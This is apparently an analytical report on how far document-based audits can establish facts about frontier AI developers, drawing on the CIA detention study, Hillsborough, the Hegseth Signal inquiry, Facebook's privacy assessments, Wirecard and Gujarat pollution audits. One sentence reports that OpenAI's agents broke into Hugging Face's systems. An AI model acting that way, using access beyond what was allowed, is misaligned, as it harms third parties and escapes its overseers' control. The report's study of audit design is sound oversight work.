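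Records can also strongly support a claim that an event happened, such as that staff ran the cyberattack tests on 3 March. Such tests leave automatic logs, the model's raw answers, a charge for computing time, and perhaps a message sharing the scores. To fake the tests, staff would have to forge entries in several systems, some run by other teams. IAASA notes that auditors ordinarily gain more assurance when evidence from different sources is consistent than when they consider each item on its own.

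It is much harder to show from documents that a control worked in practice. The release gate is an important control at an AI developer. It requires a model to pass certain checks and approvals before release. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) advises auditors of financial controls that confirming a manager signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review was effective. PCAOB staff want auditors to find out what the reviewer compared the figures with, how large a difference would have prompted further questions, how the reviewer resolved such differences, and whether the reviewer had the necessary competence and authority.

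For a release gate, the auditor would want to know which test result would have made the manager refuse, and whether the manager had the power to refuse. Documents may show some of this. An email in which the manager sent results back with questions, or a launch delayed a week because of them, is better evidence than twenty fully ticked forms. The auditor also has to choose which releases to examine. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors who select suspicious cases cannot project their findings onto the rest. But frontier developers release few enough major models that an auditor could examine every one.

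Documents are even weaker evidence of why someone made a decision. Suppose a developer brings a launch forward by a week. The minutes record that testing finished early, but a competitor had released a similar model the day before. The auditor can establish both dates, but either event could explain the decision. IAASA accepts that auditors may find little to support what managers say about their intentions. It suggests looking at whether managers have carried out their stated intentions before, what reasons they give, and whether they are able to do what they say they will. A developer that has twice postponed launches to finish its tests is more credible about the third, though its minutes still contain only the reasons someone was willing to write down.

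The claim that nothing else happened is the hardest to support, and at an AI developer the most important claim of this kind may be that there were no undisclosed training runs. IAASA uses unpaid bills to illustrate the difficulty. An auditor cannot find debts that a company left out by checking the ones it recorded. The auditor must look at later payments, suppliers' statements and other places where a missing debt would appear. Similarly, checking every training run on a developer's list cannot reveal one that is not on it. The auditor needs a separate total to compare the list with, such as all the computing power the developer bought or used.

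Under Rule 803(7), courts accept a missing entry as evidence that something did not happen if the organisation regularly kept records of such things. An auditor could use this approach if a developer gives every safety incident a numbered ticket and the numbers have no gaps. It would not help with an incident that staff discussed only in private messages.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to show how much confidence an audit supports. Auditors get more access at each higher level and rely less on the company's word.

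| Level | Length and access | Interviews | What auditors can detect | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months; testing through the model's programming interface, written statements from the company, some internal information about the system | Key staff, about governance and reporting lines | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and other documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems or training runs; any deliberate concealment |
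| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least; partial access to model internals, sample logs, computing records, decision records, past incidents | Staff in safety, security, policy and product | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
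| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; full access to models, plus training data and internal messages about safety and security | All relevant staff | Most concealment; material misstatements; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as collusion between several parties; compromised hardware suppliers |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks | Staff, at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks; unknown flaws in cryptography |

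At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment. They might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They would have learned something useful about the system but little about the company. At AAL-2, auditors could report that they had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release gate for one model. They would still be assuming that the company was not actively deceiving them. Auditors can rule out large undisclosed training runs only at AAL-3 and above, and only with adequate records of how the company used its computing power.

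Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. By their rough estimates, an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the two highest levels would cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they judged that AAL-1 was already achievable, expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026, and thought the higher levels might follow in 2027 with heavy investment.

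A document-only audit does not reach even AAL-1, the lowest level, which includes tests of the system and some interviews. METR's October 2026 misalignment review, which relied on a single company report, would therefore fall below it. The levels also combine several things that can vary separately. For example, a reviewer who spent months with a developer's decision records and logs but met none of its staff would have much of the access of AAL-2 without its interviews. A single level would describe that review poorly, so an auditor should also report what evidence was missing.

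### How much is a checklist worth?

The imaginary developer from earlier could give its auditor only a completed checklist, signed by a manager who had since left. The auditor can use Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief given new evidence, to estimate roughly how much that checklist should count. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

Suppose that, before seeing any paperwork, the auditor is 80% confident that the manager really reviewed the test results and signed off the release. If the manager did, there is a 95% chance that a completed checklist exists, allowing for the possibility that the company lost it. The auditor also needs to estimate how likely a completed checklist would be without a real sign-off, for example because an assistant filled it in.

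Among 1,000 releases like this one, the manager would really have signed off 800, and 760 of those would have a checklist. If 30% of the other 200 have a checklist despite having no real sign-off, that adds 60 more. Of the 820 checklists, 760 would be genuine, so finding one should raise the auditor's confidence that the manager really signed off from 80% to about 93%.

Now suppose the company's software blocks every release until someone has ticked all the boxes. Staff in a hurry will tick them whether or not the manager has read anything, so the chance of a checklist without a real sign-off might be 90%. Then 180 of the 200 releases without a sign-off have a checklist, and 760 of all 940 checklists are genuine. A checklist raises the auditor's confidence in a real sign-off to only about 81%, so stricter enforcement has made the paperwork weaker evidence.

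A better record would be a log, held by an outside firm, showing that the manager opened the test results and approved the release. Suppose a real sign-off is as likely to leave this log entry as it is to leave a checklist, but only 2% of releases without a sign-off would have the entry. Then 4 of the 200 releases without a sign-off would have one, and the auditor's confidence that the sign-off happened would reach about 99.5%.

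| Record | Chance it exists without a real sign-off | Confidence if found, starting from 80% | Confidence if found, starting from 50% | Confidence if missing, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 30% | 93% | 76% | 22% |
| Checklist that the software demands | 90% | 81% | 51% | 67% |
| Log held by an outside firm | 2% | 99.5% | 98% | 17% |

A document's weight therefore depends on how likely it would be to exist if the claim were false. The railway engineer's report was weak evidence because the railway would have wanted a favourable account whether or not its train had been driven carefully. Auditors prefer outside sources partly because those sources usually have less reason to produce a record of something that did not happen.

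Strong evidence can also bring auditors who start out disagreeing close to agreement. An auditor who starts out 80% confident in the company and one who starts out 50% confident would both be at least 98% confident after seeing the log. If they saw the checklist that the software requires instead, they would still be about 30 percentage points apart.

Learning that a record never existed can change an auditor's confidence more than finding it would. In the 30% case, finding the checklist raises confidence by 13 points, while learning that it never existed lowers it by 58. An auditor who sees only what the company chooses to send may never learn that a record is missing.

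Extra documents help only if they could have come out differently. Suppose the release software emails the whole team when someone ticks the last box on a checklist. The email exists whenever the completed checklist does, so the auditor's confidence should stay at 93%. An auditor who mistook the email for independent evidence of the same strength would raise their confidence to about 98%.

Nobody can know these percentages exactly, but an auditor can investigate the one that matters most. The company's calendar may show that the manager was on holiday during an earlier release. If that release has a completed checklist with the manager's signature, forms can appear without a review. The auditor can also compare when the test results arrived with when the manager signed, since a gap of two minutes would be too short to read them.

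The 2% figure for the log assumes that nobody at the company can alter it. If an employee could add an entry afterwards, the log would be only slightly stronger evidence than the checklist.

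## Have inquiries based on documents reached findings that held up?

Outside reviews of AI developers are too recent for anyone to know which of their conclusions will last. Official inquiries in other fields have a longer record, and three of them had to work without witnesses whom investigators would normally question. A US Senate committee studied the CIA's secret prisons, a British panel re-examined a disaster at a football ground, and the Pentagon's inspector general looked into the defence secretary's use of a messaging app.

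### The Senate study of CIA detention

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons overseas. It used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, such as waterboarding and long sleep deprivation, on 39 of them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the CIA, voted 14 to 1 in March 2009 to review the programme. Reid (2014), in *CIA Oversight Report*, told the Senate that staff combed through more than 6 million pages, and Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, put the figure at 6.3 million. The full study runs to about 6,700 pages with 38,000 footnotes and, according to Document Afterlives, an online archive, remains classified. The public has an executive summary of about 500 pages.

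The committee could issue subpoenas, but it obtained most of its records by agreement with the CIA, which let committee staff read them on a computer network at a CIA building. The CIA held back about 9,400 documents while the White House considered whether to claim executive privilege, a president's right to keep some advice confidential. The committee repeatedly asked for them but never received them.

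The Senate Intelligence Committee conducted no interviews of its own. In August 2009 the Attorney General, Eric Holder, widened a criminal investigation into the CIA's destruction of interrogation videotapes to cover the treatment of detainees. Feinstein explained that the Justice Department refused to coordinate with the committee, so anyone who answered its questions might have increased their legal risk, and that the CIA would not instruct employees to attend. The committee's Republicans withdrew from the work because they expected key witnesses to refuse to talk.

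Sources disagree about how long this obstacle lasted. *Minority Views* (Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, 2014), the dissent of six Republican members, says twice that the criminal investigation closed in August 2012 and once that it closed in August 2013. A PolitiFact fact-check, *Marco Rubio says committee's torture report failed to include interviews* (Sherman, 2014), repeated the later date. The Justice Department's announcements support the earlier one. In June 2011 the department dropped every inquiry except those into the deaths of two detainees (*Statement of the Attorney General Regarding Investigation into the Interrogation*, 2011). It later closed those two cases without charges (*Statement of Attorney General Eric Holder on Closure of Investigation*), and Petraeus told CIA staff on 30 August 2012 (*Message from the Director*, 2012).

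When the committee approved its study on 13 December 2012, most potential witnesses had been clear of the criminal investigation for almost eighteen months, and all of them for more than three months. The investigation explains why the committee began without interviews, but not why it finished without them. Greer (2020), in *Examining the Shortcomings of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 'Torture Report'*, adds that the CIA could never have stopped former employees from talking, and that some had already written books about the programme. Greer was a CIA lawyer from 2010 to 2018 and was not involved in the interrogations.

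Feinstein's main reply was that the witnesses had already been interviewed. The committee had summaries of more than 100 interviews by the CIA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, and material from its oral history programme. Those interviewed included George Tenet, who had led the CIA when it held most of the detainees, as well as interrogators, lawyers and medical staff. They had answered many of the same questions while the programme was running or soon after it ended. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor, told Sherman that this testimony could be more reliable than what officials might have told a committee they saw as hostile.

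Chambliss and colleagues replied that the committee could not rely on the interviews while also concluding that CIA personnel had given the inspector general inaccurate information. This is a good objection to taking the interviews as true, but the committee could still compare them with cables written at the time. An auditor learns something when an official's account contradicts a cable, even if the official was wrong. However, the committee could not ask the official to explain the contradiction.

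### Which of the study's findings needed a witness?

In one early dispute, the records were more accurate than a senior witness's testimony. When the committee learned in December 2007 that the CIA had destroyed the videotapes, the agency's director, Michael Hayden, said that its cables were a more than adequate record of the sessions. Four committee staff members then read the cables and, according to Feinstein, found descriptions of brutal, round-the-clock interrogations that differed starkly from Hayden's testimony. The published study has a 38-page appendix comparing testimony he gave in April 2007 with CIA records. He had suggested that the programme obtained intelligence from every detainee, but the records showed that 34% of the 119 detainees had produced no intelligence reports.

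Some findings required little more than comparing dates. The CIA had told its inspector general that information from Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the 2001 attacks, helped lead to the arrest of Saleh al-Marri. But US authorities had arrested al-Marri in December 2001, more than a year before the CIA held Mohammed. The CIA and the Republican minority both conceded the error, though they said Mohammed's information had mattered in al-Marri's later prosecution.

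Other findings depended on conversations that nobody had fully recorded. The study reported that, according to CIA records, no CIA officer had briefed President George W. Bush on the specific techniques before April 2006, by which time the agency had used them on 38 of the 39 detainees. Bush says he was briefed in 2002, before the CIA used any of the techniques. Chambliss and colleagues called the CIA's records on the matter contradictory and incomplete. The committee had Tenet's old interview with the inspector general but never asked him about the briefing itself. The 9,400 missing documents may also be relevant, since the White House had an interest in them.

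The study also concluded that the CIA had avoided or impeded oversight by Congress. The minority answered that the CIA gave the committee's members and staff more than 35 briefings between 2002 and 2008, and that nobody could tell how much officials had disclosed in the restricted briefings without asking the participants. The committee could at least have interviewed the senators and congressional staff who took part, since the criminal investigation did not threaten them.

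A third disputed claim was that CIA officers had done no research on successful interrogation strategies while officials were drafting the order that authorised the programme, or afterwards. The minority objected that such a claim is hard to support without talking to the officers. An officer could have telephoned an expert or read a book without making a record of it.

Interviews would have done less to settle the fiercest argument, about whether the harsh techniques worked, because both sides had read the same cables and disagreed about what counted as a harsh technique. The study treated information that the detainee Abu Zubaydah gave in April 2002 as coming before the techniques, which the Justice Department approved that August. The minority counted the techniques as starting in April, when interrogators kept him awake for 126.5 hours out of 136.

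The hardest question was whether CIA officials had lied. Greer points out that staff found no record of a plan to deceive in 6.3 million pages, and argues that the study never seriously explored how far officials made their mistakes in good faith. The lack of such a record is strong evidence against a coordinated plot across the agency. It is weaker evidence about officials who kept repeating a claim they had stopped checking, because they would have had no plan to write down. Telling carelessness from dishonesty required asking officials what they had believed.

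The CIA sent a 130-page response in June 2013, six months after the committee approved the study. It blamed the study's errors partly on the exclusive use of documents and partly on the committee staff's unfamiliarity with how the agency analyses intelligence. The staff then spent about sixty hours with CIA personnel. According to the minority, the staff left some analysts who had come to explain certain records waiting outside the room. Feinstein said the committee had corrected one bullet point, which did not affect its conclusions, and had noted other disagreements. The minority described a larger rewrite, in which the committee dropped two of its original twenty conclusions as headline findings and removed a false accusation about intelligence from Shkai, in Pakistan. Whichever account is fairer, checking the draft with the CIA before the vote would have caught some errors sooner, even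 without formal interviews.

The study's chronology has held up best. Greer, who thinks most of his former colleagues saw the study as biased, still calls the chronology "by far the most comprehensive public accounting available". He also reports that David Cole, a human rights lawyer and strong critic of the CIA, came to think the study was unfair to the agency on whether the techniques worked.

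### Hillsborough

On 15 April 1989 a crush at Hillsborough, a football stadium in Sheffield, killed 96 Liverpool supporters. Statewatch's *UK* (2021) gives the toll as 97, counting a man who died of his injuries in 2021. South Yorkshire Police blamed drunken and ticketless fans. In 1991 the inquests, hearings at which a coroner and jury establish how people died, returned verdicts of accidental death, which the victims' families fought for two decades.

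The government eventually set up a panel to obtain and examine the records. The Hillsborough Independent Panel's *Hillsborough Report 2012* (2012) says its founders made the panel "deliberately and distinctly" different from an inquiry. It could not compel anyone to testify or produce a file. More than 80 organisations still opened their records, and the panel praised South Yorkshire Police for setting an example. The BBC's *Hillsborough papers* describes 18 months of work on more than 450,000 pages, including cabinet minutes and files from the police, the city council, the coroner, and the fire and ambulance services.

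Public pressure helped make up for the Hillsborough panel's lack of legal powers. More than 30,000 people had attended a memorial on the disaster's twentieth anniversary, and any organisation that refused to release its files would have had to explain itself to them. Most of the people who ran these organisations in 1989 had also left by then, so those who released the files were seldom exposing their own conduct.

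The panel's best-known finding came from comparing versions of police officers' written accounts of the day. The force had sent many of these accounts back for changes before passing them on as evidence. The BBC (2012) reported that the panel found 164 statements with significant amendments, 116 of which had negative comments about the policing removed. The panel could establish this without any officer admitting it because the earlier drafts had survived.

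The medical records also did not support the police and coroner's account of the deaths. The original inquests had assumed that nobody could have been saved after 3.15 pm, but the panel concluded that 41 of the 96 had the potential to survive beyond that time. According to the panel's summary, in Liverpool FC's *The panel's report in full*, documents, television pictures and security-camera footage showed a few isolated examples of aggressive or abusive behaviour but otherwise did not support the police allegations about fans.

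These findings led the prime minister and the chief constable to apologise on the day of publication, and the High Court to quash the inquest verdicts in December 2012. Scraton, the report's primary author, says the report also led to new criminal investigations.

Fresh inquests into the Hillsborough disaster opened in 2014 and heard witnesses for about two years. David Duckenfield, the police commander on the day, admitted that he had lied when he said fans had forced open a gate. He also accepted that his failure to close a tunnel leading to the overcrowded pens had directly caused the deaths. In April 2016 the jury found that the 96 victims were unlawfully killed and that the fans' behaviour had not contributed. The panel had heard no sworn witnesses, but those at the inquests supported its account of the fans. Duckenfield's answers revealed more about his personal responsibility than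 the documents could.

Criminal courts convicted none of the police officers. A jury acquitted Duckenfield of manslaughter in 2019, and a trial over the amended statements collapsed in 2021. The judge ruled that changing the statements could not amount to perverting the course of justice, because the police had prepared them for a public inquiry that was not a court. The ruling did not overturn the panel's finding that someone had changed them.

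The panel also concluded that the changes were part of an effort to shift blame onto the fans. A single deleted sentence could have many explanations, such as a lawyer removing an officer's opinion. But tidying alone is a poor explanation when 116 out of 164 heavily amended statements lose criticism of the police. Documents can sometimes support a finding about motive if there are enough of them and they show the same pattern.

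### The defence secretary's Signal messages

The Pentagon case is much smaller, and the inquiry did not rely on documents alone. In March 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, sent details of imminent air strikes in Yemen to a group on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The group's 19 members included the editor of *The Atlantic*, whom the national security adviser had added by mistake. The magazine published the messages, and two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

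The Department of Defense Inspector General (2025) conducted sworn, recorded interviews with ten current and former officials. Hegseth declined an interview and would not hand over his personal phone, but he sent a written statement dated July 2025. The department supplied only part of the chat, because some messages had been automatically deleted before anyone took screenshots on 27 March. The department also held a fuller transcript from the White House but refused to share it, saying it had not created the document.

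Investigators filled the gap with *The Atlantic*'s published screenshots. They compared Hegseth's message of 11.44 am on 15 March with an email marked secret that the operation's commander had sent the previous evening. The launch and strike times matched, and so did the sentence "We are currently clean on OPSEC", meaning that the plan was still secret. Hegseth confirmed in a statement that he had received the email and typed the message.

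The department's lawyers questioned the magazine's transcript because it lacked at least one message that appeared in Hegseth's partial copy. They supplied no documents to support their wider explanations, so the inspector general left those explanations out of the findings and printed them at the back of the report. The missing message was a fair reason to doubt that the transcript was complete, but it gave little reason to doubt the most important message, which the sender had confirmed.

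The inspector general found that Hegseth broke department rules by using a personal phone and an unapproved app for official information, and that the department failed to keep the records as the law requires. The inspector general also found that Hegseth created a risk to US pilots, although no harm followed. Reaching these findings required only the message, the time it was sent and the rules.

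It was harder to establish whether the details were still secret when Hegseth sent them, because he had the authority to declassify them. He wrote that he had used details that were "either not classified, or that I could safely declassify". An interviewer would have asked which of the two he meant, when he decided, and whether he told anyone. An official at the operation's command knew of no request to declassify the email. According to NPR's *Pentagon watchdog finds Hegseth risked the safety of U.S. forces* (2025), the inspector general acknowledged his authority but did not determine whether he had declassified the information before he shared it.

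Each side could then use the report to support its view. The Pentagon's chief spokesman said that it absolved Hegseth, while *Pentagon Inspector General Releases Report on Hegseth's Signal Use* (McBrien, 2025) highlighted the finding that he "did not comply" with policy. Because Hegseth declined the interview, the inspector general had a statement from him that answered only the questions he had chosen to address.

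Missing records limited the inquiry as much as the missing interview did. One official told investigators that Hegseth had posted the same strike details in a second Signal group, called "Defense Team Huddle", but investigators could not confirm this because nobody gave them copies of the messages.

### What the three inquiries shared

| Inquiry | Records | Sources outside the body under scrutiny | Testimony | What it could not settle |
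|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate study | 6.3 million pages, minus about 9,400 documents | Records from other departments | More than 100 summaries of inspector general interviews; CIA testimony and written answers | Unrecorded briefings; whether officials knew that their claims were false |
| Hillsborough panel | Over 450,000 pages | More than 80 organisations, plus television footage | Police statements in several versions; evidence from earlier hearings | Individual legal responsibility |
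| Signal report | Emails, part of the chat, written statement | *The Atlantic*'s screenshots | Ten sworn interviews, none with Hegseth | Whether he had declassified the details; what other groups received |

The Senate and Hillsborough investigators had many records, and most of the useful ones dated from the events. The Pentagon's investigators had far fewer, but they had the disputed message itself. All three inquiries had evidence that the organisation under scrutiny had not written for them, and all could read or hear testimony from people close to the events. Their firmest findings were about what somebody did, sent or changed.

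These cases are not a fair sample, because people remember them for what the investigators found. An inquiry that relied on misleading files and found no problems might never attract attention unless someone later exposed the truth, as has happened with audits that approved false claims. The three cases show that documents can expose misconduct despite missing witnesses, but they don't show how often such inquiries succeed.

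### Would a voluntary audit of an AI company meet the same conditions?

An AI developer probably keeps enough records. Its training logs, test results and internal messages could easily exceed the Hillsborough archive. But a developer that volunteers its records can choose which to release. When METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, it had only that report to work from. METR's access was much closer to the Senate committee's during its eleven weeks at the company, when its staff had broad internal data and conducted about fifteen interviews.

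The Hillsborough panel had no power to compel disclosure either, but it dealt with more than 80 organisations whose files overlapped. If the police had withheld a letter to the coroner, the coroner might still have produced it. An AI company holds nearly all the records of its own safety decisions, so other organisations could seldom fill a gap in its files. It also faces less public pressure to release them than the organisations involved in a disaster that killed 96 people. A company that lets staff discuss safety on apps with disappearing messages could lose evidence, as the Pentagon did, without anyone deciding to hide it.

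Independent sources are easiest to find when something goes wrong outside the company. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face could examine its own servers without relying on what OpenAI disclosed. There is no comparable source for a release meeting or a decision to skip a test. Former employees may have kept their own account of events, but they can share it only if their confidentiality terms allow. In the Signal case, the decisive outside source was a journalist who had joined the chat by accident, which an auditor cannot plan for.

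Earlier testimony is the condition that AI companies could most easily improve. Staff of the CIA's inspector general, who had a legal duty to report to Congress, had questioned the main participants years before the Senate study began. AI developers have no equivalent, although they may interview their own staff after an incident or ask for their views before a release. Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 worked a little like a record of earlier testimony, because METR could see from the published first answers that some had changed.

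A developer could have someone outside the product team interview the people involved within days of an incident or a major release, and keep the notes unedited. An auditor who arrived two years later could then read what they had said, even if some of them had left. The notes would be weaker evidence than the CIA interviews if the interviewer reported to the managers whose decisions were in question, and staff might speak less freely if they knew an outsider would eventually read the notes. The auditor could still check the notes against the logs, as Senate staff checked officials' claims against cables.

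The largest difference between these inquiries and an audit of an AI developer may be the type of question. The inquiries did best with questions such as whether someone had altered a statement or sent a message, and a developer's records could similarly show whether staff ran a test before a release. But companies usually want an auditor to confirm something broader, such as that managers took the results seriously or that the remaining risk is low. Whether managers took the results seriously is a question about people's reasons and attention, where all three inquiries had the most trouble. The level of remaining risk is a technical judgement that testimony could not settle, though a witness might reveal doubts that the report left out.

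The firmest findings in all three cases also went against the organisation that held the records, which had no reason to invent evidence against itself. An auditor can trust an AI company's files less if they contain only reassuring documents, because a careless company could also produce such files by choosing which documents to supply.

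## When have document checks approved something false?

Professional auditors have approved documents that turned out to be badly wrong. The accounting firm PwC judged Facebook's privacy controls effective during years when a political consultancy was collecting data on tens of millions of its users. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard, relying on confirmations of money that nobody has ever found. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists measured how often pollution auditors' reports were false.

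### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2012 Facebook accepted an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. The order barred Facebook from misrepresenting how much access it gave others to users' information, and required an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. PwC's *Report of Independent Accountants* (2013) covered the first 180 days and was favourable, as were the reports with the same title in 2015 and 2017, which each covered two years.

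According to *FOIA Cases*, a page by the US campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the consultancy Cambridge Analytica illicitly collected Facebook users' data from 2014 to 2016. Both of PwC's two-year assessments overlapped with this period, and the estimated number of users affected later rose to 87 million. MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 data audit said Facebook's practices were A-OK* noted that Facebook learned of the breach in late 2015, more than a year before the last assessment period ended. It was not known whether Facebook had told PwC. EPIC (2018) obtained a redacted copy of the 2017 assessment through a freedom of information request.

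PwC's opinion was about a document called "Management's Assertion", in which Facebook's managers stated that the privacy programme was in place and its controls worked. Accountants who examine an assertion are supposed to test the evidence for it, so PwC did not necessarily take the managers' word. But PwC judged the statement against "Company-specific criteria", not a general standard of privacy.

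The FTC later alleged that Facebook's settings and disclosures let it share people's information with apps that their friends had downloaded, and that many users did not know they needed to opt out. An assessor checking whether Facebook followed its own programme could have missed this, because Facebook might have complied with an inadequate programme.

The FTC (2019) announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook and a stricter order. The assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not "rely primarily on assertions or attestations" from the company's managers. An attestation is a formal signed statement that something is true. Because the order says "primarily", the assessor can still use such statements as supporting evidence, much as auditors can use inquiry under the PCAOB standard. The FTC also gained the power to approve or remove the assessor.

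### Wirecard's confirmed balances

PwC may never have received the damaging information about Facebook. Wirecard's auditors received false information, and a great deal of it.

Wirecard belonged to the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. Much of its reported profit came from three partner firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, which supposedly processed card payments for customers Wirecard had referred. Wirecard said the partners paid most of what they owed into escrow accounts, which a trustee held as security against losses. After the *Financial Times* questioned whether the customers were real, Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG in October 2019 to investigate the years 2016 to 2018.

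In its *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), KPMG explained why it could not determine, after six months, whether the revenue from the partners existed. Wirecard had supplied almost nothing but electronic copies, which KPMG could not authenticate. KPMG received no bank statements for payments of about €1 billion into the escrow accounts, and Wirecard said that the trustee had stopped answering its requests.

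KPMG had only the trustee's quarterly balance confirmations, which gave a total but no individual payments. It found no discrepancy between Wirecard's books and the confirmations, but a discrepancy was very unlikely because Wirecard's bookkeepers had entered one sum each quarter to bring the books up to the confirmed total.

KPMG had similar trouble with the customers. It asked for the real names behind 34 labels in one partner's statements but never received them for the years in question. Wirecard supplied names for 2019, and KPMG found 32 of the 33 companies in official registers. This was good evidence that the companies existed, but not that they had done business through Wirecard.

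Wirecard also repeatedly postponed interviews with key staff and delivered some documents months late. Its managers never signed the final letter KPMG had requested to confirm what they had told it. Wirecard had said it kept no formal minutes of its quarterly checks with the partners before 2018. On 23 April 2020, four days before KPMG finished, EY handed over minutes of the 2016 and 2017 checks. KPMG noted the contradiction but did not check whether the minutes were authentic.

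The most reassuring evidence was more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019. KPMG compared them with the partners' statements for that month, and the totals differed by no more than 0.017%. It had so far found no significant reason to doubt the data, but stressed that its work was unfinished. In September 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026), the presiding judge in the trial of three former Wirecard managers said the court had found no sign that the partner business existed. If so, someone had made up both the records and the statements, and their close agreement was not evidence that the transactions were real.

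Wirecard presented KPMG's findings as good news, announcing on 28 April that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of false accounting (Wirecard, 2020). Five days later, in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), the company claimed that the partner revenue had been verified to the standard of an annual audit, and listed the balance confirmations among the documents it had supplied.

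EY had accepted the trustee's confirmations in its audits for 2016 to 2018. They counted as strong evidence because auditing standards rank a knowledgeable outsider above the company itself. But Wirecard had appointed the trustee, and could not show KPMG that anyone had checked whether the trustee was reliable. For those years, KPMG saw nothing from the bank that supposedly held the money.

In late 2019 a new trustee took over, and the money supposedly moved to two other banks. When KPMG staff visited one of them in March 2020, a branch employee told them the balances were held for Wirecard. Scanned confirmations addressed to EY, apparently from both banks, followed within two weeks. KPMG would not treat them as reliable until the departments responsible for such enquiries had replied to it directly, and the pandemic had delayed those replies.

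On 18 June 2020, Wirecard disclosed that its auditor could not obtain sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion in the trust accounts, as BTW Media recounts. The company collapsed a week later. Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* reported that all the accounts' financial records were forged. Forged confirmations had therefore passed in earlier years, as the supposed balances grew, before failing in the audit for 2019.

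More recent coverage of the trial puts the missing sum at €1.7 billion. AWP's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* reported that the insolvency administrator had still found no trace of it. A former Wirecard manager in Dubai has confirmed the prosecution's account in all essential points. The former chief executive, Markus Braun, maintains that the business was real and that others stole the proceeds. The court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026).

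### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Wirecard's forgers had to deceive the auditors. In Gujarat, many auditors appear to have made up the false figures themselves.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. On paper, an audit firm could work for the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

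*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. It estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

In a two-year experiment run with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the re-measurements.

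The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured emissions at some of these plants, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The contrast was sharpest for suspended particulate matter, the fine particles in boiler smoke.

| Particulate readings | Auditors' reports | Independent re-measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit, old system | 7% | 59% |
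| Just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), old system | 73% | 19% |
| Just below the limit, new rules | 39% | 14% |

Day-to-day variation in emissions can explain some difference between two readings, but not why nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit when only 19% of the colleges' readings did. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors had fabricated data, choosing figures that would pass without attracting attention.

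Under the old system, a clean report was weak evidence that a plant met the particulate limit. Out of every 100 plants, auditors reported 93 as within the limit, but the colleges found only 41 within it. Leaving aside changes between visits, at least 52 of the 93 clean reports were therefore false, and a plant over the limit had at least an 88% chance of getting a clean report. At best, a clean report would have raised a reader's confidence that a plant was within the limit from 41% to 44%.

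Particulates were an extreme case. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. When choosing plants under the old system, the colleges gave priority to those whose auditors were also working under the new rules, so the selection was not entirely random.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants that had not hired them than at plants that had. The improvement therefore did not come only from better firms joining the scheme.

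Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The fall was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties from the regulator. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

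Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, but this comparison was not randomised. The researchers also cautioned that the results might not apply to other industries or countries.

### Would interviews or outside confirmation have helped?

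The checks at Wirecard failed mainly because records were forged, those at Facebook because the company controlled the records and criteria, and those in Gujarat because the auditors depended on their clients.

An auditor's best defence against forged records is to go directly to whoever should hold the original. Asking a bank branch employee did not expose Wirecard's missing money, though a reply from the banks' central departments would have. The auditor therefore has to choose the right person to ask as well as the right institution.

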